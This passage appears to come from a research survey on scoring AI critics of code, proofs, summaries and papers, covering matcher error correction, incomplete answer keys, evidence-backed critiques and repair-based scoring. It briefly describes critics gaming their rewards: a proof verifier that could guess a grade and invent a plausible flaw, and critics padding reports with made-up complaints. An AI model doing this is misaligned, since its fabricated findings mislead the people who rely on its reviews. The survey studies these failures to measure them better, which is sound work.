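Kumar and colleagues later tested the language model by pairing critiques with errors from different answers, and it wrongly gave credit in only 3 of 300 cases. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 repeat a sample of the language model's decisions. It agreed with 92% of them for the critic without the source and 96% for the critic with it. These checks make the language model more credible than the quote matcher. But the mismatched pairs were easy to reject, because an error in a different answer usually concerns something else. A complaint that quotes the right sentence for the wrong reason is a harder test.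 In addition, no person read the language model's decisions.

The conclusion that the source helps doesn't depend on either matcher. The collection has its own scoring program, which also measures overlapping text but accounts for precision, so quoting everything lowers the score. On this measure, three critics had F1 scores of 0.19 to 0.22 without the source and 0.34 to 0.48 with it. How much the source improves recall is much less certain.

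### Three points for the right line

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used a program that awards points for several kinds of similarity. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean, including Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and each contained five planted errors. The program compares every finding in a review with every planted error in the piece:

| What the finding does | Points |
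|---|---|
| Cites the same line as the error | 3 |
| Cites a line within five lines of it instead | 1 |
| Uses keywords from the answer key | 4 × the share of keywords used |
| Gives the same type of error | 1 |

A finding earns credit for its highest-scoring error if that score is at least 2 points, so citing the right line is enough. Critique B of the averaging function, which blamed integer division, would pass with 3 points. A finding could also pass with 2 points by citing a line four away from the error and naming the right type of error, without using any of the keywords.

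A correct finding can also fail to match. If a reviewer names a section instead of a line, the finding will probably get no points for location. To match, it then needs to include half the keywords, or a quarter of them if it gives the right type.

Small details of such a scheme can change whether a finding counts as a match. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), describes a matcher for the same 30 pieces but requires a score above 2, so the finding four lines away would fail.

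The later paper's main result is that two different models found more errors than one model used twice. One review each by Claude and GPT-5.4 together matched 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude matched 64 (42.7%). Song did not check the matches by hand and warns that the matcher may treat the reviewers' styles differently.

Language may bias the matching. In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, while most of the other reviews were in Korean, like the answer key. English reviews would lose keyword points, though line numbers earn the same points in any language. The number of findings could also matter, because each one is another chance to cite a correct line by luck. Judging from the published precision and recall, GPT-5.4 listed about seven findings per piece, compared with 4.5 for Claude.

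The bias would have to be large to explain the whole result. If the matcher gave almost no false credits, it could erase the 14-point gap only by missing about a quarter of the errors that the two Claude reviews found and none of those that the mixed pair found. It would actually have to miss more than a quarter, because the mixed pair included a Claude review that would also have lost credit. A smaller bias could still account for part of the gap.

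### One model, two instructions

Changing the instructions can matter more than changing the model. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied AI medical scribes, which turn a conversation between a doctor and a patient into a clinical note. Claude Opus 5 searched notes from three products for possible errors. In a separate step, the same model judged 1,295 of these possible errors under two sets of instructions, with the same note and transcript each time.

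This experiment had no answer key, so the model had to decide whether each candidate was a real error rather than whether it matched a known one. The share it confirmed is therefore a kind of precision, not recall.

The strict instruction was to refute a candidate "if at all defensible" and to reject it when uncertain. The lenient instruction was to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even if the error was minor or arguable. Claude confirmed 121 candidates (9.3%) under the strict instruction and 1,023 (79.0%), including all of those 121, under the lenient one. Replacing Claude with GPT-5.5 under the strict instruction raised the share confirmed only to 17.8%.

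The two instructions also differ in what they count as an error. The strict one excludes anything clinically immaterial, while the lenient one includes minor documentation problems. The choice of instruction therefore affected some types of complaint more than others. For text under the wrong heading, a panel of models following the strict instruction confirmed 4.3% of candidates, while the lenient review confirmed 88.5%. The highest rate for any type under the strict instruction was 30.8%, and no type exceeded 94.3% under the lenient one. Under the strict instruction, a critic that reported only misplaced text would therefore look about one-seventh as precise as one that reported only the type with the highest rate. Under the lenient instruction, it would trail that same critic by at most 5.8 percentage points.

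The comparison between scribe products changed similarly. The share of candidates confirmed differed 4.5-fold between products under the strict instruction but only 1.2-fold under the lenient one, and two of the three products swapped ranks.

Clinicians' judgments don't settle which instruction is better. Two clinicians accepted all 13 of the candidates they saw that the strict panel had rejected, which suggests that the panel rejects real errors. But the researchers had drawn these 13 from candidates that the panel considered important. The clinicians also accepted 45 of the 46 items they judged, so they may have been inclined to accept whatever they saw.

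### Testing a matcher on known cases

An evaluator can measure a matcher's mistakes by giving it cases with known answers. Farrag (2026) did this in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, which compares ways to review software designs. Each of 47 design documents contained nine planted defects. The reviewers included a single model, with or without the conversation that had led to the design, and a five-stage review tool from Google.

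In a pilot, Farrag matched findings to defects by comparing strings of text and found that the error rate differed between reviewers. Farrag then switched to three models from different companies, which did not know which reviewer had written a finding. They faced two kinds of control:

- A planted match is a finding that another model writes to describe a known defect. The matcher should give it credit.
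- A sham is a description of a defect that the document doesn't contain. The matcher should not credit any review with finding it.

With its first instructions, the matcher credited more than 5% of the shams when run on the Google tool's reports on the first 12 documents. Farrag clarified how closely a finding had to match and finalized the new wording before scoring the other 35 documents. Across the four main review conditions, the final matcher credited 3,362 of 3,384 planted matches (99.3%) and 26 of 2,256 shams (1.2%).

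The overall rate of false credit for shams was low, but it differed between reviewers. The Google tool running on Claude Opus received 11 of the 26 false credits, on 282 shams (3.9%), compared with a rate of 0.8% for the other three conditions together. Longer reports don't explain the difference, because the tool's reports averaged 21.3 findings and the single model's averaged 23.0. The tool's findings may have been vaguer. Farrag also points out that a reviewer can make the same false allegation as a sham, in which case the match is correct.

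### Correcting a score for the matcher's errors

Researchers can also use the results from controls to correct a critic's score. Let r be the critic's true recall and p its observed recall. Let s be the matcher's sensitivity, the share of correctly identified flaws that it credits, and let f be its false credit rate, the share of missed flaws that it credits anyway.

The critic finds a share r of the reference flaws, and the matcher gives credit for s of those. The critic misses the remaining 1 − r, and the matcher gives credit for f of those. Therefore

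p = sr + f(1 − r) = f + (s − f)r

and solving for r gives

r = (p − f)/(s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to models that grade other models' work.

Suppose a critic has an observed recall of 0.40. With the rates from Farrag's controls, its corrected recall is

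(0.40 − 0.0115)/(0.9935 − 0.0115) = 0.396

so the matcher's errors barely matter. With s = 0.85 and f = 0.15, it is

(0.40 − 0.15)/(0.85 − 0.15) = 0.357

This second matcher makes each mistake 15% of the time, but the critic missed more flaws than it found, so the matcher has more chances to give false credit than to overlook a finding. The two mistakes would cancel out only if the true recall were 50%.

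The correction can widen a gap between critics. Farrag's single model without the conversation had an observed recall of 50.4%, and the Google tool had 44.9%. Correcting the single model with the 0.8% false credit rate for reviewers other than the tool, and the tool with its own rate of 3.9%, gives recalls of about 50.3% and 43.0%, so the gap grows from 5.4 points to 7.3. Farrag's own calculation, which also used separate rates for each type of defect, gave a gap of 7.8 points.

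False credits matter most when true matches are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used a matcher with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a false credit rate of 3.2% to decide whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a paper. The observed match rate was about 5% to 8% for pairs that included a human reviewer and about 20% for pairs of AI reviewers. The formula lowers the first range to about 2% to 6% but leaves the 20% almost unchanged. The uncorrected rates therefore overstate how often human reviewers make the same criticisms as other reviewers.

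### When leniency favors one critic

If the matcher has the same s and f for two critics, their observed recalls differ by

p₁ − p₂ = (s − f)(r₁ − r₂)

As long as s is greater than f, the better critic stays ahead, though the gap shrinks. For example, a lenient matcher might recognize every correct finding (s = 1) but give credit for 15% of the missed flaws (f = 0.15). Critics with true recalls of 60% and 20% would then score 66% and 32%. The weaker critic gains more because it missed more flaws.

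In a test on news summaries, Kumar and colleagues found that their language-model matcher was nearly equally lenient toward both critics. It gave credit more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, by 21 points for the critic without the source and 19 points for the critic with it. Switching to Claude Haiku 4.5 would therefore lower both scores but hardly change the comparison.

The ranking can reverse when the matcher's error rates differ between critics. Suppose critic A has a true recall of 40% and critic B has 36%, and the matcher recognizes 95% of the correct findings from each. A writes short, specific reports, so the matcher wrongly credits it with only 2% of the errors it missed. B writes long, vague reports, so the matcher wrongly credits it with 12% of the errors it missed. A's observed recall is then 39% and B's is 42%.

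Longer reports can raise the false credit rate, as Farrag's data show. Adding the Google tool's intermediate reports to its final report raised observed recall from 44.9% to 52.0%, but it also raised false credits from 11 to 24 of the 282 shams. If sensitivity stayed the same, corrected recall rose from about 43% to 48%, so roughly two of the seven points gained were due to the matcher.

A correction must therefore use separate error rates for each critic. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with shared rates can produce a confident conclusion that the worse model is better. Two judges graded the models' answers to biology questions, and for one judge, s − f was 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B.

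The same algebra applies to critiques, although the judges in that study graded answers. If the correction uses the same rates for both critics, it divides the observed gap between them by s − f. When s − f is 0.3, a false gap of 5 points becomes one of almost 17. In some of Fiedler's simulations, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the uncorrected one.

### When the controls are unlike real findings

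Even with separate matcher error rates for each critic, the corrected recall can be wrong, because the formula assumes that the matcher makes mistakes as often on real findings as on controls. A planted match is probably clearer than most real findings, because whoever wrote it had seen a description of the defect. A real critic may describe only part of a defect or combine it with another problem. Suppose a matcher recognizes 99.35% of planted matches but only 80% of a critic's own correct findings. If observed recall is 40% and the false credit rate is 1.15%, true recall is about 49%, but the correction based on controls gives 39.6%.

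Shams can also be too easy to reject. A matcher may reject a defect that no finding resembles but accept a complaint about the right passage that gives the wrong reason. If such near misses raise the real false credit rate to 10% while sensitivity stays at 99.35%, an observed recall of 40% means a true recall of about 34%. Critique B would therefore be a more demanding control than a complaint about an unrelated line.

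Farrag's results give some reason to worry that the correction doesn't fully account for matcher errors. The corrected gap between the single model and the Google tool was 7.8 points under the final matching instructions. Under the earlier instructions it was 3.9, and the interval included zero. If the controls had captured each matcher's errors accurately, the two corrected gaps should have differed only by sampling error. Two more models examined 114 cases where the two sets of instructions had led to different decisions, and they disagreed with each other on 81.

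The single model was better at noticing that a design left out an agreed decision if it could read the earlier conversation. This difference was much larger and more robust, with a corrected advantage of 32.6 points under the final instructions and 31.2 under the earlier ones. A matcher would have to treat the two conditions very differently to create a gap that large.

The formula can also fail when a matcher or judge finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. With p = 0, the corrected rate is zero or negative, whatever the judge's sensitivity. The same paper warns against measuring sensitivity on one unit and applying it to another. For example, an evaluator who tests a matcher on single findings may get the wrong rates for whole reports with 20 findings each.

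Human labels on each critic's real findings would test the matcher more directly, but the sample has to be large enough. Suppose people identify 200 correct findings from one critic, and the matcher recognizes 160 of them. The matcher's estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. For an observed recall of 40% and a false credit rate of 1.15%, the corrected recall could be from about 46% to 53%, so a lead of two or three points over another critic would still be uncertain.

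## Real flaws that the answer key does not list

If a critic finds a real flaw that is not in the answer key, even a perfect matcher will report no match, and many evaluators then count the finding as false. Song scored the test on Korean pieces this way, so a reviewer who reported a real flaw that nobody had planted lost precision for it.

Suppose an answer key lists 10 bugs, and a critic reports 40 different problems, 6 of which match the key. Its measured precision is 6/40, or 15%. Someone then examines the other 34 findings and confirms that 25 are real bugs, which raises precision to 31/40, or 77.5%. In general, if a share m of the findings match the key and a share v of the rest prove real, then

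precision = m + (1 − m)v

Recall is harder to correct. The critic found 6 of the 10 listed bugs, or 60%. Adding the 25 new bugs to the key would raise its recall to 31 out of 35, or 89%, but only because the critic supplied all the additions. Another critic that found 25 different bugs would score much lower on the enlarged key.

An incomplete key can also inflate the false alarm rate, because works that the evaluator believes are sound may contain flaws. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers made 195 rejections of programs believed to be correct. The researchers later found defects in the programs behind 137 of these rejections, which left 58 apparent false alarms. They already knew the results when they made this check, which may have influenced it.

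### PROBE: what agents find and what maintainers fix

Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, measured how much an incomplete key can matter. They took copies of 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025. Their key lists 2,457 bugs in those copies that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months, so it leaves out every bug that nobody fixed in that time.

Some entries in the answer key are not genuine bugs. The researchers checked 100 by hand and rejected 12. If that share holds throughout the key, a critic that found every genuine bug in it would have a recall of only 88%.

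Coding agents running on ten models then searched the projects a few files at a time. They were told to report even speculative bugs, because a separate check would follow. A program discarded pairs in which the finding and the reference bug had little in common, and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the rest. According to the paper, two reports match if fixing the root cause of either one would also fix the other. The actual prompt is somewhat looser because it also allows a match when one bug is part of the other, so a broad complaint can match a narrow bug.

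In validation, experts had identified 67 matches among 17,177 pairs of findings, and the matcher averaged 98.8% precision and 97.6% recall over five runs. There it compared agents' findings with each other, whereas in the benchmark it compares them with bug reports that a model wrote from maintainers' fixes. The matcher may do worse on those reports, but it would have to fail far more often than it did in validation to explain why more than 90% of the agents' findings had no match.

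Paina and colleagues next had a panel of AI judges test 100 findings from each of nine models. To confirm a bug, a judge had to write a program that triggered it through an interface real users call. Judges could rely on reasoning alone if a demonstration was infeasible, for example because the bug depended on precise timing. They also had to decide whether the project was meant to handle the input that triggered the bug. When the first two judges disagreed, two others examined the finding, and if those also disagreed, the result was inconclusive.

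The panel confirmed 96% of the findings that matched the key and 84% of those that didn't, leaving out the inconclusive ones. Precision therefore rises from about 7% to

0.07 × 0.96 + 0.93 × 0.84 = 85%

| Model | Findings | Precision against the key | Confirmed by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4,204 | 6.9% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6,675 | 6.7% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5,019 | 8.1% | 94% |
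| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3,093 | 7.6% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2,774 | 7.0% | 89% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 6,029 | 7.0% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3,867 | 6.4% | 73% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8,372 | 4.8% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,472 | 5.8% | 64% |

The same three models come last on both measures, but scoring against the answer key understates how far behind they are. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash get almost the same score against the key, but they are 22 points apart when the panel checks their findings.

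The panel probably confirmed too many findings. One of the researchers graded 180 of the findings without seeing the panel's verdicts. On the 131 where both reached a decision, they agreed 93% of the time, and in all nine disagreements the panel had confirmed a finding that the researcher rejected. If the researcher was right, 28 of the 131 findings were false and the panel confirmed nine of them. Applying the correction for matcher errors from the previous section lowers the 85% to about 78%. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 28 false findings, but it is still about eleven times the precision measured against the key.

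### Real bugs and bugs worth fixing

Maintainers may leave a real bug unfixed because it isn't worth their time. Paina and colleagues estimate from how quickly fixes tailed off that maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 9,400 of the original bugs within five to ten years. A critic that reported exactly those bugs would score only 26% to 47% precision against the 18-month key.

The agents fall well short of even that. Extending the key to ten years would raise their precision from about 7% to between 21% and 27%, so more than two thirds of their valid findings would still be unfixed. The ten-year estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from 18 months of data. The researchers fitted three curves that gave similar results within that period but predicted that maintainers would eventually fix anywhere from 13,000 to 748,000 bugs.

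The unmatched findings are also not a random sample of the flaws missing from the key. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Code that failed to handle one supported kind of input made up 7.7% of the findings and 18.0% of the fixes. Paina and colleagues conclude that the key reflects maintainers' priorities. It could also reflect which bugs users notice and report. Sending maintainers a random sample of the agents' findings and seeing which they fix would help distinguish between the two explanations.

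The share of real findings may also fall as an evaluator combines more runs. Ten runs of GPT-5.6 Luna produced 7,472 distinct findings, 1,783 of which first appeared in the last five runs. A project contains a finite number of bugs, so if new findings kept appearing indefinitely, most of them would eventually be false. The 89% for Luna comes from a single run and may not hold for all ten together.

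### Searching published papers without a key

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for errors in 2,500 published AI papers without an answer key. They asked GPT-5 to list only objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions, then had it review its list and remove false positives. GPT-5 flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

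The study's authors, who had an interest in the checker doing well, checked all 316 findings from 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They drew the 60 papers only from those where the checker had reported a potentially substantive mistake, about 27% of the total. Precision could be different on the rest.

Most of the confirmed mistakes were small. In one, the text gave 500 optimization steps but a table gave 1,000. The reviewers judged 86 of the 263 substantive, meaning the mistake could change a result, affect its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. Precision is therefore 83% if any genuine mistake counts and 27% if only substantive ones do.

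Many of the false positives came from converting PDFs to text. In one paper the conversion dropped a square root, and the checker objected to the resulting formula. A reader with the original paper could dismiss that kind of false finding faster than one that requires reworking a proof.

Human review of the checker's findings can't reveal the errors it missed. To estimate recall, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them on average over three runs. If the precision and recall figures both applied to natural errors in all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 objective mistakes (4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60). But planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, as earlier tests on papers and code showed, so the 60% is a weak basis for this estimate.

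An AI critic can find a real error but leave people much of the work of confirming it. GPT-5 objected that a step in a proof about graph neural networks didn't follow. The theorem implied that two different graphs could never have the same representation. A human reviewer constructed two small graphs that did, which showed that the theorem was false, not just its proof. If GPT-5 had supplied those graphs, the reviewer would only have needed to check a few lines of arithmetic.

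### Critiques that carry their own evidence

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, require critics to supply this kind of evidence. They want to compare models on problems that people can no longer solve or grade in full and that have no trustworthy answer key.

They call the evidence a witness. It is something that certifies an error and that a verifier can check by reading only a small part of the answer, such as a counterexample, a failed test or a contradiction between two lines. For a question q and an answer a, a critique consists of a claim and a witness w. It is valid if

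Check_V(w; q, a, B) = upheld

where V is the verifier, which may be a person or a model, and B is the time or other resources it can spend. The other possible results are "rejected" and "unresolved". The definition requires that the verifier never uphold an invalid witness.

The input [2, 4] is a witness for the averaging function because anyone can run the function on it and see the wrong result. Critique A said only that the results may be wrong. Adding this input would make the critique valid even though it still wouldn't identify the divisor, because a witness can prove that a flaw exists without explaining it.

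Marro and colleagues' own test was stricter about explanations. Eight models wrote mathematical questions, answered each other's questions and criticized the answers. Judges were to reject a critique that misdiagnosed the error in a wrong answer, so critique B would fail. They were to uphold a critique that mixed true and false claims, so critique D, with one correct complaint and seven false ones, could pass. However, the rules also allowed judges to reject a critique for making too many claims.

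### Where witnesses fall short

In practice, verifiers make mistakes. One answer confused two ways of measuring the size of an operator, and the critic pointed this out. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, voted against the critique even though its explanation supported it. The other judges voted correctly, and the protocol sends split votes to people. But people saw only 44 of about 620 claims that an answer was wrong. The models settled the rest unanimously, so a mistake they all made would have gone unnoticed.

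Some real flaws are also hard to demonstrate briefly. A reviewer may correctly suspect that a study's participants were unrepresentative but be unable to prove it from the paper. A program may fail only once in a million runs. Marro and colleagues partly allow for this by letting critics object that an answer leaves out steps needed to check it. Allowing this objection catches some hidden errors, but it also penalizes correct answers that are badly explained.

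Requiring a demonstration can favor critics that specialize in flaws that are easy to demonstrate. In PROBE, a particular input was enough to trigger 83.9% of the agents' findings, compared with 74.3% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. The maintainers' fixes included a larger share of bugs that appeared only in a particular environment or that a person had to notice on the screen. A judge running short test programs will find those bugs harder to confirm.

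An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong. Marro and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, compare 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same questions, and it judged 160 pairs (4.2%) incompatible. If GPT-5.4 was right, at least one answer in each of those pairs contains an error that the critics missed. The share was at most 0.4% for pairs of answers from the four strongest models, but two models can make the same mistake, and their answers would then agree.

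### Three ways to treat unmatched findings

**Counting unlisted flaws as false** takes little effort and gives the same result every time. It is reasonable if the evaluator wants to know how well a critic predicts which bugs maintainers will fix. But in PROBE it was wrong by more than 70 points as a measure of whether the critic's complaints were true.

Scorers can exclude findings that match nothing in the answer key. In the example at the start of this section, only the 6 matched findings would remain, so precision would be 100%. A critic could then add any number of invented complaints without lowering its score, as it can under a mention rule.

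A milder version leaves out only the findings that a checker can't confirm or reject. The researcher who graded 180 of PROBE's findings confirmed 103, rejected 34 and was unsure about 43. Precision is 75% without the unsure cases, 57% if they all count as false, and 81% if they all count as real. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) gives error rates for AI code review both with and without unverifiable claims, so readers can see how much the rates depend on them.

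**Checking unmatched findings separately** is the only one of the three approaches that measures how many of them are real, but it costs much more. PROBE's matcher cost $5 to $8 per 1,000 findings, while its panel cost $0.86 per finding. An evaluator can reduce the cost by checking a random sample. With 100 sampled findings per critic and a true precision of 85%, the margin of error is about seven points, which is small enough to distinguish GPT-5.4 from Claude Sonnet 5 but not from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

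A separate check needs a clear standard for what counts as a real flaw. Asking a model whether a comment is useful, as *CR-Bench-v2* does, or plausible, as *SWE-PRBench* does, leaves much more to the judge than asking for a program that triggers the bug. Like a matcher, the checker also needs to be tested on sham findings, because a checker that confirmed everything would pass a test that used only findings that match the key.

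## Judging a critique by the repair or training it produces

The repair rule saves the evaluator much of the effort of matching findings to an answer key and checking the ones that don't match. The evaluator tests only the revised work, for example by running a program or comparing a final answer with the known one. The rule also measures whether the work improves, which is what most people want from a critique.

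### The right step without the right reason

In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a repair requirement to ProcessBench after finding critics that named the right step without understanding the error. In one problem about counting handshakes, annotators had marked step 2 of the solution as the first mistake. The critic also named step 2, but its corrected solution gave 22 handshakes instead of 12. Without the repair requirement, ProcessBench would have given it full credit.

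One scoring rule gives a critic credit only if it names a step within one step of the annotated error and also produces a correct solution. A lucky guess at the step therefore gets no credit on its own.

Tang and colleagues used this rule to test SCRIT, a method for training a critic on its own critiques. The model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reads a correct solution to a problem, criticizes a different solution and writes a corrected version. The same model then checks the correction, and the critique can enter the training data only if the check finds no error. Once trained, the critic works without seeing a correct solution.

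The first row below gives the untrained model's ordinary ProcessBench scores, taken from *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025). The other rows use the stricter rule. All scores are F1, calculated as in ProcessBench.

| Critic and rule | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, step only | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, step and repair | 68.9 | 50.9 | 25.5 | 20.0 |
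| Qwen2.5-72B after SCRIT, step and repair | 80.2 | 60.0 | 32.5 | 27.8 |
| o1-mini, step and repair | 88.0 | 81.1 | 53.0 | 38.6 |

With a fifth dataset included, SCRIT raised the average from 37.8 to 45.0, while o1-mini scored 58.9.

Requiring a repair lowered the untrained model's score by 7 points on grade-school problems (GSM8K) but by about 30 on the two olympiad-level sets. The two papers may have used different prompts, so these gaps are approximate. The drop is probably larger on hard problems because a critic can notice a false step in an olympiad solution without being able to finish the problem. A failed repair is therefore weak evidence that the critic misunderstood the error.

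SCRIT's training data has the same bias. The model's check passed 91.8% of critiques on GSM8K problems but 27.1% on olympiad problems, so the critic was trained on fewer examples of errors in solutions to hard problems. The check still helped in a smaller experiment, where removing it lowered F1 under the stricter rule from 40.2 to 37.2.

### Solving the problem again

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark by the same team, scores only the repair. The critic reads a question and another model's solution, then writes a critique followed by a corrected solution. About half of the original solutions are wrong. The score is the share of corrected solutions with the right final answer.

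The team wanted an alternative to the verdict rule. Graduate students had reviewed critiques of mathematical solutions, and 81.3% of the critiques gave the correct verdict. Nearly a third of those either missed the real error in a wrong solution or reported a nonexistent error in a correct one.

A critic can also get credit under the repair rule by ignoring the solution and solving the problem again. Tang and colleagues told critics to criticize first and correct afterwards, and 98 of 100 sampled responses did. Following that order doesn't show that the corrections depended on the critiques, because a model can write a useless critique and then solve the problem from scratch.

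They compared each model's score with 50%, roughly what a model would get by leaving every solution unchanged. A better baseline is how often the model answers correctly without seeing any solution.

| Model | Solving alone | Correcting another model's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 67.6% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 61.0% |
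| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 55.8% |

All six models beat 50%, but four of them did at least as well by solving the problems alone. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B corrected 88.6% of the solutions but could solve 96.7% of the problems unaided, so the 38.6-point gain over 50% may not come from criticism. These models are old, but telling whether a critique helped gets harder as models improve, because a stronger model can solve more problems without it.

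Critics also made some correct solutions wrong. On the science questions in MMLU-STEM, only 37.0% of GPT-4o's corrected solutions were right, so it would have scored higher by changing nothing.

In the study's best-known result, only o1-mini improved when correcting its own solutions, from 59.3% to 62.6%. The whole gain came from two of the eight datasets, where its first attempts had scored far below those of every other model. On College Math, for example, it rose from 20.1% to 44.1%, while the other models started above 40%. Its first answers may have been in a format that the scorer didn't recognize. On the other six datasets, o1-mini lost an average of 2.9 points.

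### Separating the critique from the repair

An evaluator can separate the value of a critique from the skill of the repairer by comparing several runs:

- Leaving the work unchanged gives the starting score.
- Telling the repairer to revise, without a critique, shows what it can do alone.
- A critique of some other piece of work shows whether any criticism has the same effect.
- A perfect list of the flaws shows how many the repairer can fix when it knows what they are.

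A weaker repairer is less able to solve the problem from scratch, but it will also fail more often even when the critique is good.

Kumar and colleagues also ran an experiment with most of these controls in their October 2026 paper that compared quote overlap with a language-model matcher. Models had written 1,080 responses to instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a maximum length or a required keyword. A judge reported problems with each response, the model that wrote it revised it once, and the program checked all 1,664 constraints again. The researchers repeated the experiment on factual questions and arithmetic problems.

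| What the model received | Constraints met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before revision) | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Report from a judge without the necessary material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Report from a judge with that material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Perfect report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

For the constraints and arithmetic problems, the judge in the second row did not see the task. For the factual questions, it saw the question but not the source.

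The model's score rose from 84% to 88% when it revised using reports from a judge that had seen the instructions, and to 87% when it was told only to revise. On a subset of 300 responses, telling it only to revise worked slightly better than giving it the judge's reports. The experiment therefore doesn't show that this judge's reports helped with the constraints.

Reports from the judge that had not seen the instructions clearly did harm. After reading them, the model fixed 90 failed constraints but broke 331 that it had already met. When told only to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. An evaluator who counted only the repaired flaws would have found little difference between the two. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken constraints, and the model broke the other 146 while making other changes. A test of the repair rule therefore needs to include work that is already correct,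 as much as a test of the verdict rule does.

A judge with partial information can also cause this harm. In a follow-up on the smaller subset, the judge was shown what the user wanted but not the constraints, as could happen if a company put them in hidden instructions. Acting on its reports lowered the share of constraints met by 8.0 points.

The model often failed to fix errors even when the report was perfect. About 270 constraints were unmet at the start, and the model fixed at most 128 of them, whichever report it received. Under the repair rule, a critic that correctly listed every failure would have earned credit for fewer than half of them.

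Revision without a critique can also be a misleading baseline. On arithmetic, the model broke 69 of 265 correct solutions when it was only told to revise. Compared with that baseline, the uninformed judge's reports seem to raise the score by 16 points, but the solutions revised with them were still slightly worse than the originals. Evaluators need to report both the score before revision and the score after revision without a critique.

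With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the informed judge, revision raised the three scores by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points. The gains on factual questions and arithmetic were larger than those from the perfect report, which for those tasks contained only the verdict that the answer was wrong. Explaining an error can evidently help more than a correct verdict alone. But a judge that has the source or can solve the problem may supply the right answer instead of explaining the mistake, and the repair score doesn't distinguish between the two.

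### When a grade becomes a reward

A scoring rule has more influence when developers use it to train the critic, because the critic can learn whatever behavior earns credit. *DeepSeekMath-V2* describes this problem in a verifier for mathematical proofs. The verifier lists the issues in a proof and grades it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. At first, its reward depended on the required format and on

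R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is the verifier's grade and s is the grade from a mathematician.

If a proof deserves 0, a verifier that gives it 0 gets the full reward, whether it found the fatal error or invented one. It might guess from the proof's style or the problem's difficulty that the proof is bad, then write any plausible complaint.

DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, called a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported issues exist and justify the grade. Mathematicians supplied its training data by rating the verifier's analyses. The new reward for the verifier was

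R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. An invented issue with the right grade can now earn 0 instead of 1.

The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grades stayed the same. An evaluator who looked only at the grades would have missed any improvement. However, the meta-verifier produced both the ratings and part of the reward, so the verifier may have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier in particular accepts. Ratings by mathematicians would be stronger evidence. The second check also covers only the issues on the list, so a verifier that reports one fatal error and misses three others can still get full credit.

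DeepSeek later used the two checks to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyzed each proof several times, and a majority vote of repeated meta-verifications decided whether the issues in each analysis were real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade passed meta-verification, the proof received that grade. If no analysis contained a confirmed issue, the proof received a 1. This process replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training. DeepSeek found that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but a proof whose flaws every analysis missed would have entered the training data labeled as correct.

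### Critiques of verifications

Rahman and colleagues also had a model criticize verifications, but used the results to create training data without human labels. The model judged every step of a solution, checked its own judgments for missed errors and false objections, then wrote a revised verification. They trained a smaller verifier on the revised verifications.

This second look raised the smaller verifier's ProcessBench F1 from 63.9 to 65.8, and raised the F1 of a version that explained each judgment from 59.8 to 62.1. Training on a majority vote among 16 independent verifications worked better, giving 67.5 and 65.7 respectively, but took more computation. ProcessBench scores only the step number, so these gains don't show whether the explanations improved.

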